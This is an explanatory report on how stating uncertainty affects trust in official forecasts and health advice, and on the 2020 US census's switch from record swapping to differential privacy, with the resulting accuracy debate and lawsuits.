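Evidence from other fields is mixed. Batteux and colleagues describe a study in which people learned of a terrorist attack and then saw the earlier intelligence forecasts. Participants judged forecasters more credible and less to blame if they had stated uncertainty. In a study of geological forecasts, stating uncertainty made no detectable difference to the forecaster's credibility after an unlikely event. In a study of investments, people lost trust in forecasters who had ignored uncertainty and been wrong, but did not withdraw their money.

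Lost trust may likewise have little effect on health behavior. In a pretest for *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions*, 114 people read real statements that scientists had made during the pandemic. Those who read mostly statements that later proved incorrect trusted science less than those who read mostly correct ones from the same scientists, a large difference of 0.74 standard deviations. Yet the study found no evidence that trust changed people's intentions to protect their health.

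### When the protection should fail

A range can prepare people for a wrong forecast only if they saw it and remember it. In these experiments, a "week" or "a few months" passed in minutes, and every participant had read the range in full. Batteux and colleagues warn that a real delay gives people time to forget the first message. Many people never see the range, as happened with IHME's forecast of 60,000 deaths.

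An opponent who calls the change deceit could also remove the benefit. No opponent appeared in these experiments, where the corrections came from neutral research or from the manufacturers, and few people suspected deceit. In a follow-up survey in early 2023, Stedtnitz and colleagues asked 581 people why the side-effect figure had risen from 2 to 6 in 10,000. About 77% thought that 2 had probably been the manufacturers' best guess, and 8% thought the manufacturers had exaggerated to sell more vaccines. An opponent would try to increase that 8%. The publisher can respond by pointing to its stated range if the outcome falls inside it, but if the outcome falls outside, the opponent can say that both the number and the stated error were wrong.

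Stating more doubt than the evidence supports also does harm. The CDC changed its text on vaccines and autism from describing a scientific consensus to stressing uncertainty, and researchers showed versions of the text to nearly 3,000 Americans. According to the University of Erfurt, trust in the agency fell, and people became more accepting of arguments typical of science denial, such as selective use of evidence and unrealistic demands for proof. The University of Copenhagen (2026) reports that the researchers don't consider this an argument against openness, and think officials should state uncertainty in proportion and in the context of all the evidence.

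### Warnings that advice will change

Gretton, Meyers and colleagues (2021) tested a general warning that science changes, which an agency could use even when it has no range to give. Their paper, *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes*, reports a survey of 1,399 Americans in late 2020. Everyone read four summaries of COVID-19 findings and advice, on subjects such as masks and children. Half the participants read versions emphasizing that the advice had changed, and the other half read versions emphasizing that it had stayed the same. Before the summaries, some people read a 98-word message explaining that scientific knowledge improves over time, so officials who follow the best evidence have to change their recommendations. The table gives participants' average ratings of public health authorities on a seven-point scale.

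| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness, advice unchanged | 5.17 | 4.98 |
| Trustworthiness, advice changed | 4.80 | 5.08 |
| Expertise, advice unchanged | 5.30 | 5.01 |
| Expertise, advice changed | 4.91 | 5.09 |

Reading that the advice had changed lowered both ratings by almost 0.4 points among people who had not been warned to expect change, but did no detectable harm among those who had. When people read that the advice had stayed the same, those who had been warned rated the authorities' expertise about 0.3 points lower than those who had not.

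The warning in this study came from researchers. Gretton and colleagues suspect that the same warning might look like an excuse if it came from an official revising their own advice, and suggest that one person give the warning and another the new guidance. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* also suggests that a separate source might explain more effectively that uncertainty is normal.

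In November 2018, Lyons, Merola and Reifler (*Shifting medical guidelines*) showed 1,263 people in Britain either the familiar advice to finish a course of antibiotics or new advice to stop when they felt better. Half of each group also read a caveat that medical evidence and guidance may change, which made no difference. The caveat arrived in the same message as the new advice, too late to set expectations. The reversal also did not harm the credibility of doctors or medical researchers, so there was little loss of trust for the caveat to prevent. However, the reversal reduced people's intention to follow other medical guidelines by 6 points on a 100-point scale.

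In *Quantifying the impact of disclosing uncertainty on adherence to hypothetical health recommendations*, Mendoza and D'Agostino McGowan (2022) tested with 596 people whether disclosing uncertainty in a first statement affected agreement with new, different advice that followed. Among people less inclined beforehand to agree with the new advice, early uncertainty raised the odds of greater agreement by 61%, which would increase agreement from, say, 40 in 100 people to about 52. Among those already inclined to agree, it lowered the odds by 46%, although the 95% interval just includes no effect. Perhaps the doubt in the first statement also made these people less sure of the second.

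Agencies that have published confident numbers for years need to know whether admitting uncertainty now can still restore trust. Steinert, Sternberg and Sudharsanan (2024), in *How does the communication of scientific uncertainty in times of changing evidence*, registered an experiment that could help answer this, with 4,000 to 5,000 people in each of three countries. In an imagined pandemic, the World Health Organization first recommends boiled or bottled water, and three months later switches to hand washing. A third of participants read no admission of uncertainty, a third read one both times, and a third read one only with the second recommendation. The plan uses a real organization, whereas Dries and colleagues found that most studies of uncertainty had used fictitious ones.

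### Support now against trust later

Whether a confident number or a range preserves more trust depends on how often the number turns out wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 of every 100 people trust an agency that publishes a confident number, and 58 trust one that adds a range. If the number turns out right, trust in both agencies stays the same. If it turns out wrong, trust falls to 40 for the agency that gave only the number and to 48 for the one that added a range. The table shows the average trust after the outcome is known.

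| How often the number fails (invented example) | Confident number | Number with a range |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 60 | 58 |
| 1 time in 10 | 58 | 57 |
| 1 time in 5 | 56 | 56 |
| 1 time in 2 | 50 | 53 |

A forecast given as a range scores 2 points lower than a single number when the forecast turns out right and 8 points higher when it turns out wrong. The two therefore do equally well on average when 20% of forecasts turn out wrong (2 ÷ (2 + 8)), and the range does better above that rate.

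The same formula gives a rough estimate of how often advice must change for the general warning tested by Gretton and colleagues to raise ratings on average. For perceived expertise, the warning lowered ratings by 0.29 points when advice had stayed the same and raised them by 0.18 when it had changed, so the threshold is about 60%. For trustworthiness it is about 40%. Each of these changes in ratings has a margin of error of roughly 0.2 points, so the true thresholds could be very different. In the trial by Batteux and colleagues, the uncertain announcement had no detectable initial disadvantage, so by the same formula it would be the better choice at almost any failure rate.

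An average also doesn't show when the support matters. A government that needs people to get vaccinated this month may accept losing support later, especially since nobody can undo a vaccination. An agency that publishes the same statistic every month for decades cannot accept that loss, because people will judge the next number by the last one. Dries told Undark that whether officials should ever leave out uncertainty to achieve a health goal is a question of values, of whether informing people matters more than saving lives.

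Publishers may also underestimate how often they will be wrong, as IHME did, and so think a confident message is safer than it is. The failure rate for economic statistics depends on what counts as a failure. Nearly every first estimate of British growth is later revised, but usually by too little for the public to notice. The 2025 revisions to US job figures were more noticeable.

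## How the 2020 US census added noise to its counts

Errors in a census count are less visible than errors in a forecast, because no later event reveals that a town's published population was off by three. But when the US Census Bureau published its 2020 counts, it knew that most of the local ones were slightly wrong, because it had altered them to keep people's information confidential, as the law requires.

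### Confidentiality and swapping

Title 13 of the US Code, the census law, forbids the bureau's staff to publish anything that would identify a person who answered. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), an expert review, dates this rule to 1929 and notes that staff who break it face substantial penalties. The law doesn't define "identify", which could cover only names and addresses or also a person's age, race and family ties. The bureau has adopted the broader reading, under which publishing a table without names can break the law if a reader can work out from it how one person filled in the form.

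From 1990 to 2010 the bureau relied mainly on *swapping*. It picked a household, found another in a different block with the same number of adults and children, and exchanged the two records before making its tables. It was more likely to pick households with unusual traits or in small blocks. Swapping never changed how many adults or children the tables showed on a block, but it changed their races and exact ages.

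The bureau kept the swapping rate secret because publishing it would have weakened the privacy protection, so outsiders had to guess how much error swapping caused. *Evaluating the Impacts of Swapping on the US Decennial Census* (2025) rebuilds a likely version of the method from census publications, court documents and interviews with staff. In that version, swapping can cause errors about as large as those from the 2020 method, but the two methods don't always shift a count in the same direction.

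### Rebuilding people from published tables

The National Academies know of no case in which an outsider identified someone from the swapped tables. The bureau instead bases its argument for replacing swapping on an attack that its own researchers simulated. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) tried to reconstruct individual records from 34 of the 180 sets of tables from the 2010 census.

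One example is a block in Jefferson County, Alabama, with 16 residents. One table lists four white and twelve Black residents, and another lists no Hispanic residents. A table of age by sex has one man aged 67 to 69, and so does the same table for white residents only, so he must be white and not Hispanic. The same reasoning for everyone on the block produces 16 complete records, and no other set of records fits all the tables. Anyone who already has the man's name, address and age can then learn how the census recorded his race.

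Software reconstructed individual records for the whole country by treating each published figure as an equation. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one set of records fitted the tables. The researchers then compared the reconstruction with the confidential records from before swapping. It matched on block, sex, race, ethnicity and age band for 91.9% of the population. With exact age instead of age band, the match rate fell to 46.6% because the block tables give most adults' ages only in bands.

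Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each would assign different identities. The objection is fair for exact ages but fails for age bands. Abowd and colleagues calculated that, with ages in bands, at most 20.1% of the records in any other reconstruction could differ from the swapped file, and that none of the records for the 97 million people could differ.

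### What guessing alone achieves

The more serious objection came from the University of Minnesota. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, calculated how often guesses made without the detailed tables would match. In 10,000 simulated blocks, a randomly chosen age and sex matched someone on the block 52.6% of the time. Giving everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block would be right 77.8% of the time. Together, these guesses would match on all four traits in 40.9% of cases, not far below the 46.48% match rate the bureau had reported at the time.

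This comparison favors guessing because several guesses can match the same person. If one 40-year-old woman lives on a block, ten guesses of "woman, 40" all count as matches, whereas the bureau's test uses each real person only once. But the bureau's later results support the critics on the population as a whole. In the second stage of the attack, the researchers linked the rebuilt records to a list of names, addresses, sexes and ages to learn each person's race and ethnicity. With an accurate list, the attack was right about 77.9% of the people it matched, while assuming that everyone shared the block's most common race and ethnicity was right 76.6% of the time. With the commercial lists available around 2010, which had many errors, the attack was right 41.2% of the time and the assumption 45.9%.

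These averages are a poor guide to how well the attack works on people who are unlike their neighbors. Abowd and colleagues singled out 3.4 million people who differed from the most common race or ethnicity on their block, were the only person there of their sex and age band, and lived on a block with just one possible reconstruction. With an accurate list, the attack found a matching record for 2.4 million of them and was right about 95% of those. Guessing in proportion to the block's racial makeup was right 20% of the time. Swapping, the old method of protection, prevented matches for the other million.

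The attack exposed less than 1% of the population and revealed only their race and ethnicity, which Ruggles and Van Riper consider neither very sensitive nor hard to find elsewhere. Abowd and colleagues reply that an attacker who used more of the tables might learn that a couple is same-sex, that a child is adopted, or that a home has more occupants than its lease allows. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The attack does show a real weakness in the 2010 tables, though its match rate for the whole population was poor evidence of it.

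### What differential privacy promises

A correct guess about someone is not always a breach of confidentiality. In 2020, 96.7% of the people in Lincoln County, West Virginia, were white. Anyone who guesses that a particular resident is white will probably be right, even if that resident never answered the census. *Differential privacy*, which computer scientists developed in the mid-2000s, limits only what a reader can learn because a particular person's record went into the results. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022), in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*, define it by this condition:

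P(M(x) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) ∈ E) + δ

- P is a probability, which comes from the random noise.
- M is the procedure that adds noise and produces the results.
- x is any set of census records.
- x′ is the same set with one person's record changed.
- E is any group of possible results.
- e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.
- ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss, and a smaller ε forces the two probabilities closer together.
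- δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceptions, which the bureau set at one in ten billion when it quoted values of ε.

Suppose a block has either one Asian resident or none, and the bureau adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 to the count. A published count of 3 is only about 11% more likely if the resident exists than if not, so a reader learns almost nothing. But if the bureau published the count 100 times with fresh noise each time, the average would probably be within 1 of the true count, and a reader could usually tell whether the resident exists. Each noisy figure reveals some private information, and the *privacy-loss budget* limits the total privacy loss.

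The bureau raised its privacy-loss budget several times. Early test files had an ε of 4.0 for data on people, and users found serious distortions in the counts for small areas. In April 2021, after more than 600 trial runs, the bureau chose 10.3 for the next file, according to the Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021). On 9 June, the Census Bureau (2021) announced the final budget for the redistricting file, which states use to draw voting districts. The total was 19.61, with 17.14 for data on people and 2.47 for data on housing.

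The Census Bureau made these increases to meet an accuracy target. According to the California Department of Finance's *Disclosure Avoidance Through Differential Privacy*, in areas with at least 500 people, the share of the largest racial or ethnic group had to be within 5 percentage points of the enumerated figure at least 95% of the time.

An ε of 17.14 is very large. It allows a result to be up to about 28 million times as likely with one version of a person's record as with another. This is the worst case, and a typical reader would learn far less, but a limit this high guarantees little privacy by itself. The National Academies note that it is hard to know how much protection such values give in practice.

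Better evidence comes from Abowd, Adams and colleagues, who applied the 2020 method to the 2010 records and repeated the attack on the results. Among the 3.4 million most exposed people, the attack was right about 22% of those it matched, roughly the same as guessing. When the researchers instead swapped the records of half of all homes, it was right about 78%. This shows that the noise defeats this particular attack, a narrower claim than the guarantee differential privacy gives with a small ε.

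### From the nation down to the block

The bureau called its method the TopDown Algorithm because it starts with the whole country and works down through states, counties, census tracts of about 4,000 people, groups of blocks, and single blocks. The redistricting data sort the people in each area by age group (children or adults), whether they are Hispanic, 63 combinations of races, and eight types of housing, which makes 2,016 categories. The bureau counted the people in these categories, and in various combinations of them, for each area. It then added to each count a random whole number drawn from a bell-shaped distribution centered on zero. The bureau divided the privacy-loss budget among the geographic levels and the counts, and a count with a larger share of the budget got less noise.

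The method left some figures exact. The UMass Donahue Institute (2021) notes that it adds no noise to a state's total population, which determines its seats in the House of Representatives, or to the number of housing units in any area. The Census Bureau's *2010 Demonstration Data Products* (2019), a memo on an early test file, also lists as exact the number of prisons, dormitories, nursing homes and similar facilities on each block, but not the number of people in them.

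Noisy counts can't go straight into tables, because some are negative and the counts for a state's counties no longer add up to the state's total. The bureau corrected this by *post-processing*, which *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) describes level by level. Software first found non-negative whole numbers that closely fitted the noisy national counts. It then divided these counts among the states, matching the exact state totals, and continued down to the blocks. This produced a file with one record per person, which the bureau used to make its tables. Post-processing uses no confidential records beyond the exact figures, so it adds nothing to the privacy loss.

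The noise can still produce strange results on single blocks. Full Stack Economics' *Why the 2020 census has 9 fake people in a single house* describes a one-home block to which the method added nine people who did not exist. The Census Bureau's *Protecting the Confidentiality of the 2020 Census Redistricting Data* (2021) warns that subtracting the adults on a block from its total may give an improbably large number of children.

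### The same noise in a block and in a county

Suppose the noise on every count has a standard deviation of 5, so that 95% of the time the count moves by about 10 or less. A block of 20 people may then be off by 10, half its population. A county of 100,000 that the bureau measures directly may also be off by 10, but that is only 0.01% of its population.

Now suppose that the bureau measures only the county's 1,000 blocks and adds them up. The errors partly cancel, so the total error grows only with the square root of the number of blocks. The standard deviation of the sum is 5 × √1,000, or about 158, and the county may be off by about 310, 31 times as much as with direct measurement. This is why the bureau allocated part of its privacy-loss budget to every level.

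The same arithmetic explains why areas outside the bureau's hierarchy have larger errors. School districts, legislative districts and neighborhoods are sums of smaller areas, and CTData's *An Overview of Differential Privacy in the 2020 Decennial Census* lists two factors that determine an area's noise: its distance from the hierarchy and its share of the privacy budget. The bureau tuned the algorithm to be accurate for towns and cities, and found that the shares of racial groups were reliable in those with at least about 200 to 249 people, compared with 450 to 499 for block groups.

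In the Census Bureau's *Redistricting Data* (2021), the acting director advised users to group blocks together, because then "the fuzziness disappears". In the example, going from the block of 20 people to 1,000 blocks together reduces the possible error from 50% of the population to 0.3%, but increases it from 10 people to 310. Grouping blocks is therefore more useful for someone who wants the percentage of a district that is Hispanic than for someone who needs an exact head count.

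### How removing negative counts moves people

Post-processing also creates a bias. If all the houses on a block stood empty on census day, its true count is zero. After noise with a standard deviation of 5 is added, the count is negative about half the time, and the bureau has to raise it to zero. The other half of the time it is positive, by about 4 people on average. The block therefore gains about 2 people on average, even though the noise averages zero. A block of 20 people gains almost none, because the same noise would hardly ever take its count below zero.

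The block counts must add up to the county's count, so people added to some blocks have to be removed from others. If 100 of a county's 1,000 blocks are empty and gain a total of 200 people, post-processing has to remove about 200 from the other 900. As a result, it tends to raise the counts of small blocks and lower those of large ones.

*Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection* (Kenny, McCartan and colleagues, 2023), the first independent evaluation of the bureau's two privacy methods, found in the published data that the 2020 algorithm overcounted small blocks by 2 or 3 people on average and undercounted large ones. In the bureau's own figures for blocks of about 2,000 people, the middle 90% of errors ranged from an undercount of 73 people to an overcount of 2. This is a clear bias, but the average error of 30 people is only 1.5% of such a block's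 population.

Because the bias depends on the features of a place, some of the error repeats each time the algorithm runs. Kenny and colleagues compared two independent runs on the same 2010 records and found a correlation of 0.45 between their errors in block populations. Noise alone would give a correlation close to zero.

### How large the errors were

The Census Bureau's fact sheet *Understanding Disclosure Avoidance-Related Variability in the 2020 Census Redistricting Data* measures the errors by applying the 2020 method to the 2010 census. Swapping had left the 2010 population totals exact, so the bureau could treat them as the true counts. Totals for blocks with housing were off by 4.89 people on average, and the middle 90% of errors ran from −11 to +10. The average error was 2.73 people for towns and cities, with the middle 90% from −6 to +6, and 1.75 for counties, with the middle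 90% from −4 to +4. The bureau's statisticians say errors in the 2020 census were substantially similar.

The median inhabited block has 23 residents, so a typical error of 5 people is about a fifth of its population. The count for each race on a block is typically off by about 3 people, which can be more than the number of people in a small racial group. An error of 2 people makes no practical difference in a county of 100,000.

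The noise was only one of several errors in the census. The table compares it with operational and coverage errors, which the bureau simulated based on the 2010 census. Operational errors are mistakes such as wrong answers or homes recorded in the wrong place. Coverage errors occur when the census misses people or counts them when it should not. The figures are average errors in total population, measured in people.

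| Source of error | Blocks | Counties |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and post-processing | 4.9 | 1.75 |
| Operational errors | 1.5 | 117 |
| Coverage errors | 5.5 | 964 |

In counties, coverage errors were about 550 times as large as the noise. A Census Bureau newsletter of January 2022 understated this gap. It gave −248 to +230 people as the range for operational and coverage errors combined in a county, but the fact sheet gives that range for operational errors alone and −1,841 to +2,048 for coverage errors. In 2010, as in 2020, the coverage errors were hidden in an accurate national total. The Census Bureau's *2010 Census Coverage Measurement Estimation Report* puts the national net error in 2010 at 36,000 people, or 0.01%.

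The noise matters much more in blocks. From the bureau's figures, Kenny and colleagues calculate that the algorithm increases the variance of a block's count by about 75%, so the typical error grows by about a third. Coverage errors grow with population, from an average of 0.4 people in blocks with fewer than ten residents to 14.5 in blocks with more than 1,000. Noise is roughly constant at a few people, so it's the main source of error in the smallest blocks.

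Kenny and colleagues also compared the 2020 method with swapping and found that the two produced errors of about the same size in the counts of racial groups. The visible difference was in the block totals, which swapping had left exact. They know of no figures published by the bureau on the errors from swapping in 1990, 2000 and 2010. For thirty years, then, people used block-level figures on race that were about as inaccurate as the new ones and had no way of knowing it.

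Users also got the data later and in less detail. The bureau released the main file of age, race and household data for 2010 in the summer of 2011, but didn't release the 2020 equivalent until May 2023. The 2020 file had 36 tables at block level instead of 73. The National Academies attribute the delay mainly to the bureau's late decision to adopt an untested method without a backup plan.

### A known error without a range

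Before post-processing, the bureau knows the exact distribution of the error in every count and could give each an uncertainty range. Afterward it can't easily do this, because the correction to each count depends on the other counts in a complicated way. In April 2023, the bureau released a file of noisy counts, made from the 2010 records, that had not been post-processed. Users can calculate valid uncertainty ranges from that file, but its block totals are off by 39.1 people on average, compared with 4.9 after post-processing.

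Kenny and colleagues recommend that the bureau publish margins of error that hold on average for areas of each type and size. The bureau could calculate these from its confidential records, but would then have to consider how much the margins might reveal about those records.

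## The dispute over noise in the 2020 census

The Census Bureau's scientists expected data users to welcome the new method. Unlike swapping, it did not depend on secrecy, so the bureau could publish exactly how it worked, and users would finally know how far the published counts might be from the counts it had collected. Instead, the announcement started a dispute that reached Congress and the federal courts, and many people who had relied on census data for decades came to distrust the bureau.

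### A request without a reason

In July 2018 the bureau published a notice asking people who use census data which tables they needed and for what areas. It had to divide the privacy-loss budget among the tables, but it did not explain this in the notice. *Democracy's Data Infrastructure* (Bouk and boyd 2021), a history of census controversies published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports that the request confounded users and community advocates, who answered that they needed all of the data and that it had to be accurate. A month after the notice, John Abowd, the bureau's chief scientist, announced on its blog that it would modernize its privacy protection, again without making clear how much accuracy would be lost.

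Users already had reasons to be suspicious. In March 2018 the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes the bureau, had announced that the census would ask about citizenship. Civil rights groups and statisticians expected the question to deter immigrants from answering, and the Supreme Court blocked it in June 2019. Many users also didn't know that the bureau had been altering its published data since 1990, according to *Differential Perspectives* (boyd and Sarathy 2026). When these users heard that the bureau changed its counts on purpose, they thought the practice was new. The essay, which first appeared in 2022, draws on four years of fieldwork among people who use, produce and campaign for census data.

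Steven Ruggles, the Minnesota demographer who had calculated how well guessing alone would match census records, led the opposition. He directed a service that helps researchers use census data, and he organized protest letters, contacted journalists and criticized Abowd in talks at academic meetings. His main legal argument was that the bureau had interpreted the census law too broadly, as protecting more than confidentiality.

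### Test files

Abowd's team responded to the criticism by first releasing its computer code, which users could run on records from the 1940 census. Most users instead wanted to see what the method would do to data they knew, so in October 2019 the bureau released the first of several test files showing the 2010 census data with the new method applied.

At a workshop in December 2019, demographers showed that the file was unreliable for small places and small population groups, and that post-processing had pushed up the counts of thinly populated areas. The bureau accepted this, and its scientists spent most of the next two years reducing what they later called the "unacceptable and problematic data biases and distortions" introduced by post-processing. But many of the demographers left the workshop angry. They had come to find out whether they could still do their jobs, and they did not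 see themselves as unpaid testers of the bureau's software.

Outsiders also could not accurately measure the errors in the test files. The bureau made the files from its confidential 2010 records, but outsiders could compare them only with the published 2010 tables, which swapping had already altered. Suppose a block really had four Asian residents, swapping had changed the published figure to two, and the test file showed five. A demographer would see an error of three, although the new method had caused an error of one and swapping had caused the rest. The bureau's staff knew about this problem and could check any complaint against the confidential records. Outside evaluators told boyd and Sarathy that nobody had explained the problem to them or that they had not understood what it meant.

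Politicians from both parties joined the dispute. Thirty-three Democrats in Congress wrote to the bureau demanding that it justify its plans, and one of them, Donald McEachin of Virginia, suggested that the method might be a tactic of the Trump administration. A month earlier, a Republican member had attacked Abowd as a threat to that administration's goals. In May 2020 Abowd told a group of privacy researchers that he had never imagined that "literally no one will be happy", and he apologized for having misjudged the politics.

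### Alabama's lawsuit

On 10 March 2021 the State of Alabama, Congressman Robert Aderholt and two Alabama voters sued the Department of Commerce. In its *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Their Request for the Appointment* (2021), the state called differential privacy an "unlawful statistical method" that altered the counts used for redistricting, and accused the bureau of deliberately delaying the data. The plaintiffs asked the court to stop the bureau from using the method, according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2021).

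Swapping had already changed the counts of racial groups in three censuses. The noise in block totals was new in 2020, and those totals matter most for drawing districts of equal population.

The bureau faced the opposite criticism at the same time. A paid expert witness for the plaintiffs told the Associated Press that the inventors of differential privacy would consider such a large privacy-loss budget pointless. Both criticisms could be right, because increasing the budget made the data more accurate and the privacy guarantee weaker.

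On 29 June 2021 the judges refused to stop the bureau. They also dismissed several claims, some because the plaintiffs had not shown a harm that a court could remedy and others because it was too early to decide them, according to the American Redistricting Project. The judges let other claims continue, the Daily Journal reported, including the claim that the bureau had broken the rules on agency decision-making when it adopted the method. The bureau released the redistricting data on 12 August, and the plaintiffs withdrew the case on 9 September, so it ended without a ruling on whether the law allows the bureau to add noise to its counts.

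Soon after the withdrawal, the same lawyers and experts filed another case, on behalf of the Fair Lines America Foundation, for documents about how the bureau had counted people in places such as dormitories and prisons. Differential privacy became central to that case too. A federal lawsuit over privacy methods in the 2020 count was still unresolved in June 2026, according to Beecher Local's *Census Bureau plans 2030 count as 2020 lawsuit continues* (2026).

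### The counts before post-processing

The bureau got little help from the researchers best able to defend it. A group of privacy experts filed a brief in the Alabama case explaining how an attacker could rebuild people's records and why differential privacy was the right response. They did not defend the bureau's version because they had not been able to examine it. They knew the noise was sound, but they could not tell how post-processing had changed the noisy counts without seeing the counts from before that step.

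In 2021 more than 50 researchers, technologists and city officials asked the bureau to release these counts. Some lawyers objected, boyd and Sarathy found, because redistricting depends on everyone accepting one official set of numbers. A second set containing negative populations would give anyone who disliked a map a new reason to challenge it. Releasing the counts was also a problem for the bureau because, to improve the published tables, it had produced noisy counts of details that it never meant to publish. These might reveal, for example, the racial makeup of a single prison.

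Justin Phillips, a professor at Columbia University, turned the request into a legal demand in July 2022 and sued on 31 October. In his complaint, *Justin H. Phillips v. United States Bureau of the Census*, he argued that the public could not know how much distortion post-processing had added, and that the distortion probably harmed racial minorities. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal* (2023), the bureau told Phillips on 1 December 2022 that it had deleted the noisy counts behind its 2010 test file before he asked for them, and that the census confidentiality law barred it from releasing the ones for 2020. On 2 March 2023 the bureau committee that decides such questions approved a release of the 2020 counts under the same law. Phillips agreed in April to drop the case on condition that he receive the figures by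 23 August, even if the bureau had not finished preparing them for the public.

The bureau's refusal to publish the noisy counts is hard to reconcile with its own account of the method. The protection comes from the noise, not from post-processing, so if publishing the noisy counts was unsafe, the privacy guarantee was weaker than the bureau had claimed. The additional detailed counts explain some of the caution, as does a privacy-loss budget so large that the guarantee was already weak.

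The bureau released a 2010 version in April 2023 and the counts for 2020 on 15 June, in its *2020 Census Redistricting Noisy Measurement File (NMF)* (2023). It said researchers could use the file to assess for themselves how the method had affected the redistricting data, which had by then been in use for 22 months. Researchers had held a workshop at Rutgers University in 2022 on how to analyze the noisy files, before anyone outside the bureau had them.

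### An exact count that never existed

boyd and Sarathy argue that the two sides were really disagreeing about what a census is. Their argument starts with how people had used the published numbers. Users knew that the census missed some people and counted others twice, but they assumed that everyone who did answer appeared in the tables as they had answered. They treated the tables as the truth against which to check other data. They had reason to, since they trusted the bureau and the figures had served them well.

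Users could not see the errors that might have shaken this belief. Even boyd and Sarathy could only infer from a 2021 technical presentation that the bureau had swapped 2% to 4% of records nationally in 2010. Without a figure for the error, users in practice treated it as zero.

The noise then made error visible, and the bureau defended the noise by pointing out that the old figures had also been wrong. Its scientists meant to reassure users, who instead took this as an admission. Several described a "bait-and-switch" in which the bureau justified its new method by exposing faults in data it had long asked them to trust. Some concluded that the old data must have been fine and that the bureau was exaggerating the faults.

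Finally, boyd and Sarathy argue that the bureau tried to preserve the belief that census figures are exact counts, even though its new method undermined that belief. It decided early on that its tables had to look like a count of people, with no fractions or negative numbers, partly because its other software required this and partly because anything else would have upset lawyers and judges. That decision required post-processing, which produced most of the errors that users complained about and kept outside experts from evaluating the method. They conclude that better explanations would not have been enough, and that the bureau first has to persuade people that census figures are estimates.

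This argument explains the anger over the old data well, but it makes users sound more naive than they were. The first test file had real faults, which the bureau admitted and fixed, so someone could rightly object to it in 2019 without having any illusions about the census. The argument also leaves out that users lost access to exact block totals, which they'd had for decades.

In the survey experiments on official numbers, printing a range beside an estimate hardly affected trust in the source. Census data users reacted very differently, probably because they learned of the uncertainty late. Participants in the experiments saw the number and its range together, whereas census users had worked with apparently exact figures for up to 30 years. Their experience was closer to learning that a confident announcement had been wrong, which lowered trust in several of the two-stage experiments.

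### The redistricting researchers reply

boyd and Sarathy criticized one group of researchers in particular. In May 2021 Christopher Kenny, Kosuke Imai and four colleagues had compared voting districts drawn from the published 2010 data with districts drawn from a test file, and had recommended against using the new method for redistricting. boyd and Sarathy objected that the researchers had taken the swapped 2010 data as the truth. The group answered in Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2023), *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census*.

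Kenny and colleagues argue first that a change of policy can be judged without knowing the true counts. Legislatures and courts would treat whatever the bureau published as exact, so the practical question was how districts would differ under the new method. The Supreme Court held in 1983, in *Karcher v. Daggett*, that errors in the census do not excuse states from making congressional districts equal according to the census figures. They knew of no redistricting case after 2020 in which a mapmaker, expert or judge had allowed for the noise.

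They also point out that swapping had left block totals exact, and that these were the counts that mattered most. Any difference between the published 2010 totals and the test file therefore came from the new method alone. This is correct, and it defeats the objection for population totals, though not for counts by race.

Measured this way, the differences between districts could be five or more times as large as they appeared. Districts drawn with the noisy counts to be within 0.1% of equal size might really be 0.5% apart. The errors also fell disproportionately on minority groups and Democratic voters. These results come from an April 2021 test file. The bureau enlarged the privacy-loss budget before it published the real data, partly in response to such criticism, and this made the final errors smaller.

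The bureau's best answer is that the noise is small compared with the error from missing some people and counting others twice, so districts with equal counts never had exactly equal populations. Kenny and colleagues reply that a court may see the noise differently because the government deliberately adds it to a count it already has. The bureau is right about how accurately the census describes the population, but the law treats the published figure as the population, so Kenny and colleagues are right about the legal question.

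The researchers also disagreed about privacy. Kenny and colleagues showed that census data help predict a voter's race from a name and address. For voters in North Carolina, whose registration records state their race, predictions from last names alone were wrong 40.9% of the time. Adding noisy census data about where each person lived cut the error to 15.5%. A group of privacy researchers answered that this is ordinary statistical inference, not a breach of privacy. Kenny and colleagues agree that it does not violate differential privacy, but argue that people who want to keep their race private may not care about the distinction. However, their comparison is with publishing no detailed census data. Any useful table of race by neighborhood would improve such predictions, with or without noise, so the result is a better argument against treating race as a secret than against adding noise.

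Both sides conceded some points. Kenny and colleagues admitted that some wording in their first draft was too strong. In *Better Privacy Theorists for Better Data Stewards* (2024), the privacy statistician Seeman criticizes his own field for dismissing such evidence on technical grounds. He recalls that his colleagues told data users to compare the noise with the errors from swapping, although users had no information about those errors. They also urged users to allow for uncertainty, even though contracts require many of them to use the official figure unchanged.

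### Openness that helped some users

The bureau was open about the new method by any ordinary standard. In *Algorithmic Transparency and Participation through the Handoff Lens*, Abdu, Chambers and colleagues (2024) list the code, six test files between 2018 and 2021, blog posts, handbooks, webinars, videos and consultations with tribal leaders. They used the public record to examine whom these efforts had helped.

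The bureau's test files and code helped people with the training to use them. Demographers found the post-processing errors by using the test files, and the bureau raised the privacy-loss budget after hearing from them. Computer scientists could read the code, though they lacked the noisy counts. But the technical language that computer scientists needed shut out others. In July 2022 the National Congress of American Indians complained that the bureau's consultations had been too technical to be meaningful to a lay audience, and feared that the 2020 data would be "inaccurate and unusable". The bureau had earlier refused the organization's request to publish exact state-level counts for tribal areas.

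Abdu and colleagues also argue that openness about one decision can hide others. The bureau invited comment on the size of the privacy-loss budget, which gave everyone a single number to argue over, but not on whether the law required this kind of protection, the question Ruggles most wanted to discuss. Abdu and colleagues think documents alone could not have resolved the dispute, and that each community needed someone it already trusted who understood the method and could explain it. This suggestion is plausible, but they give no example of it working.

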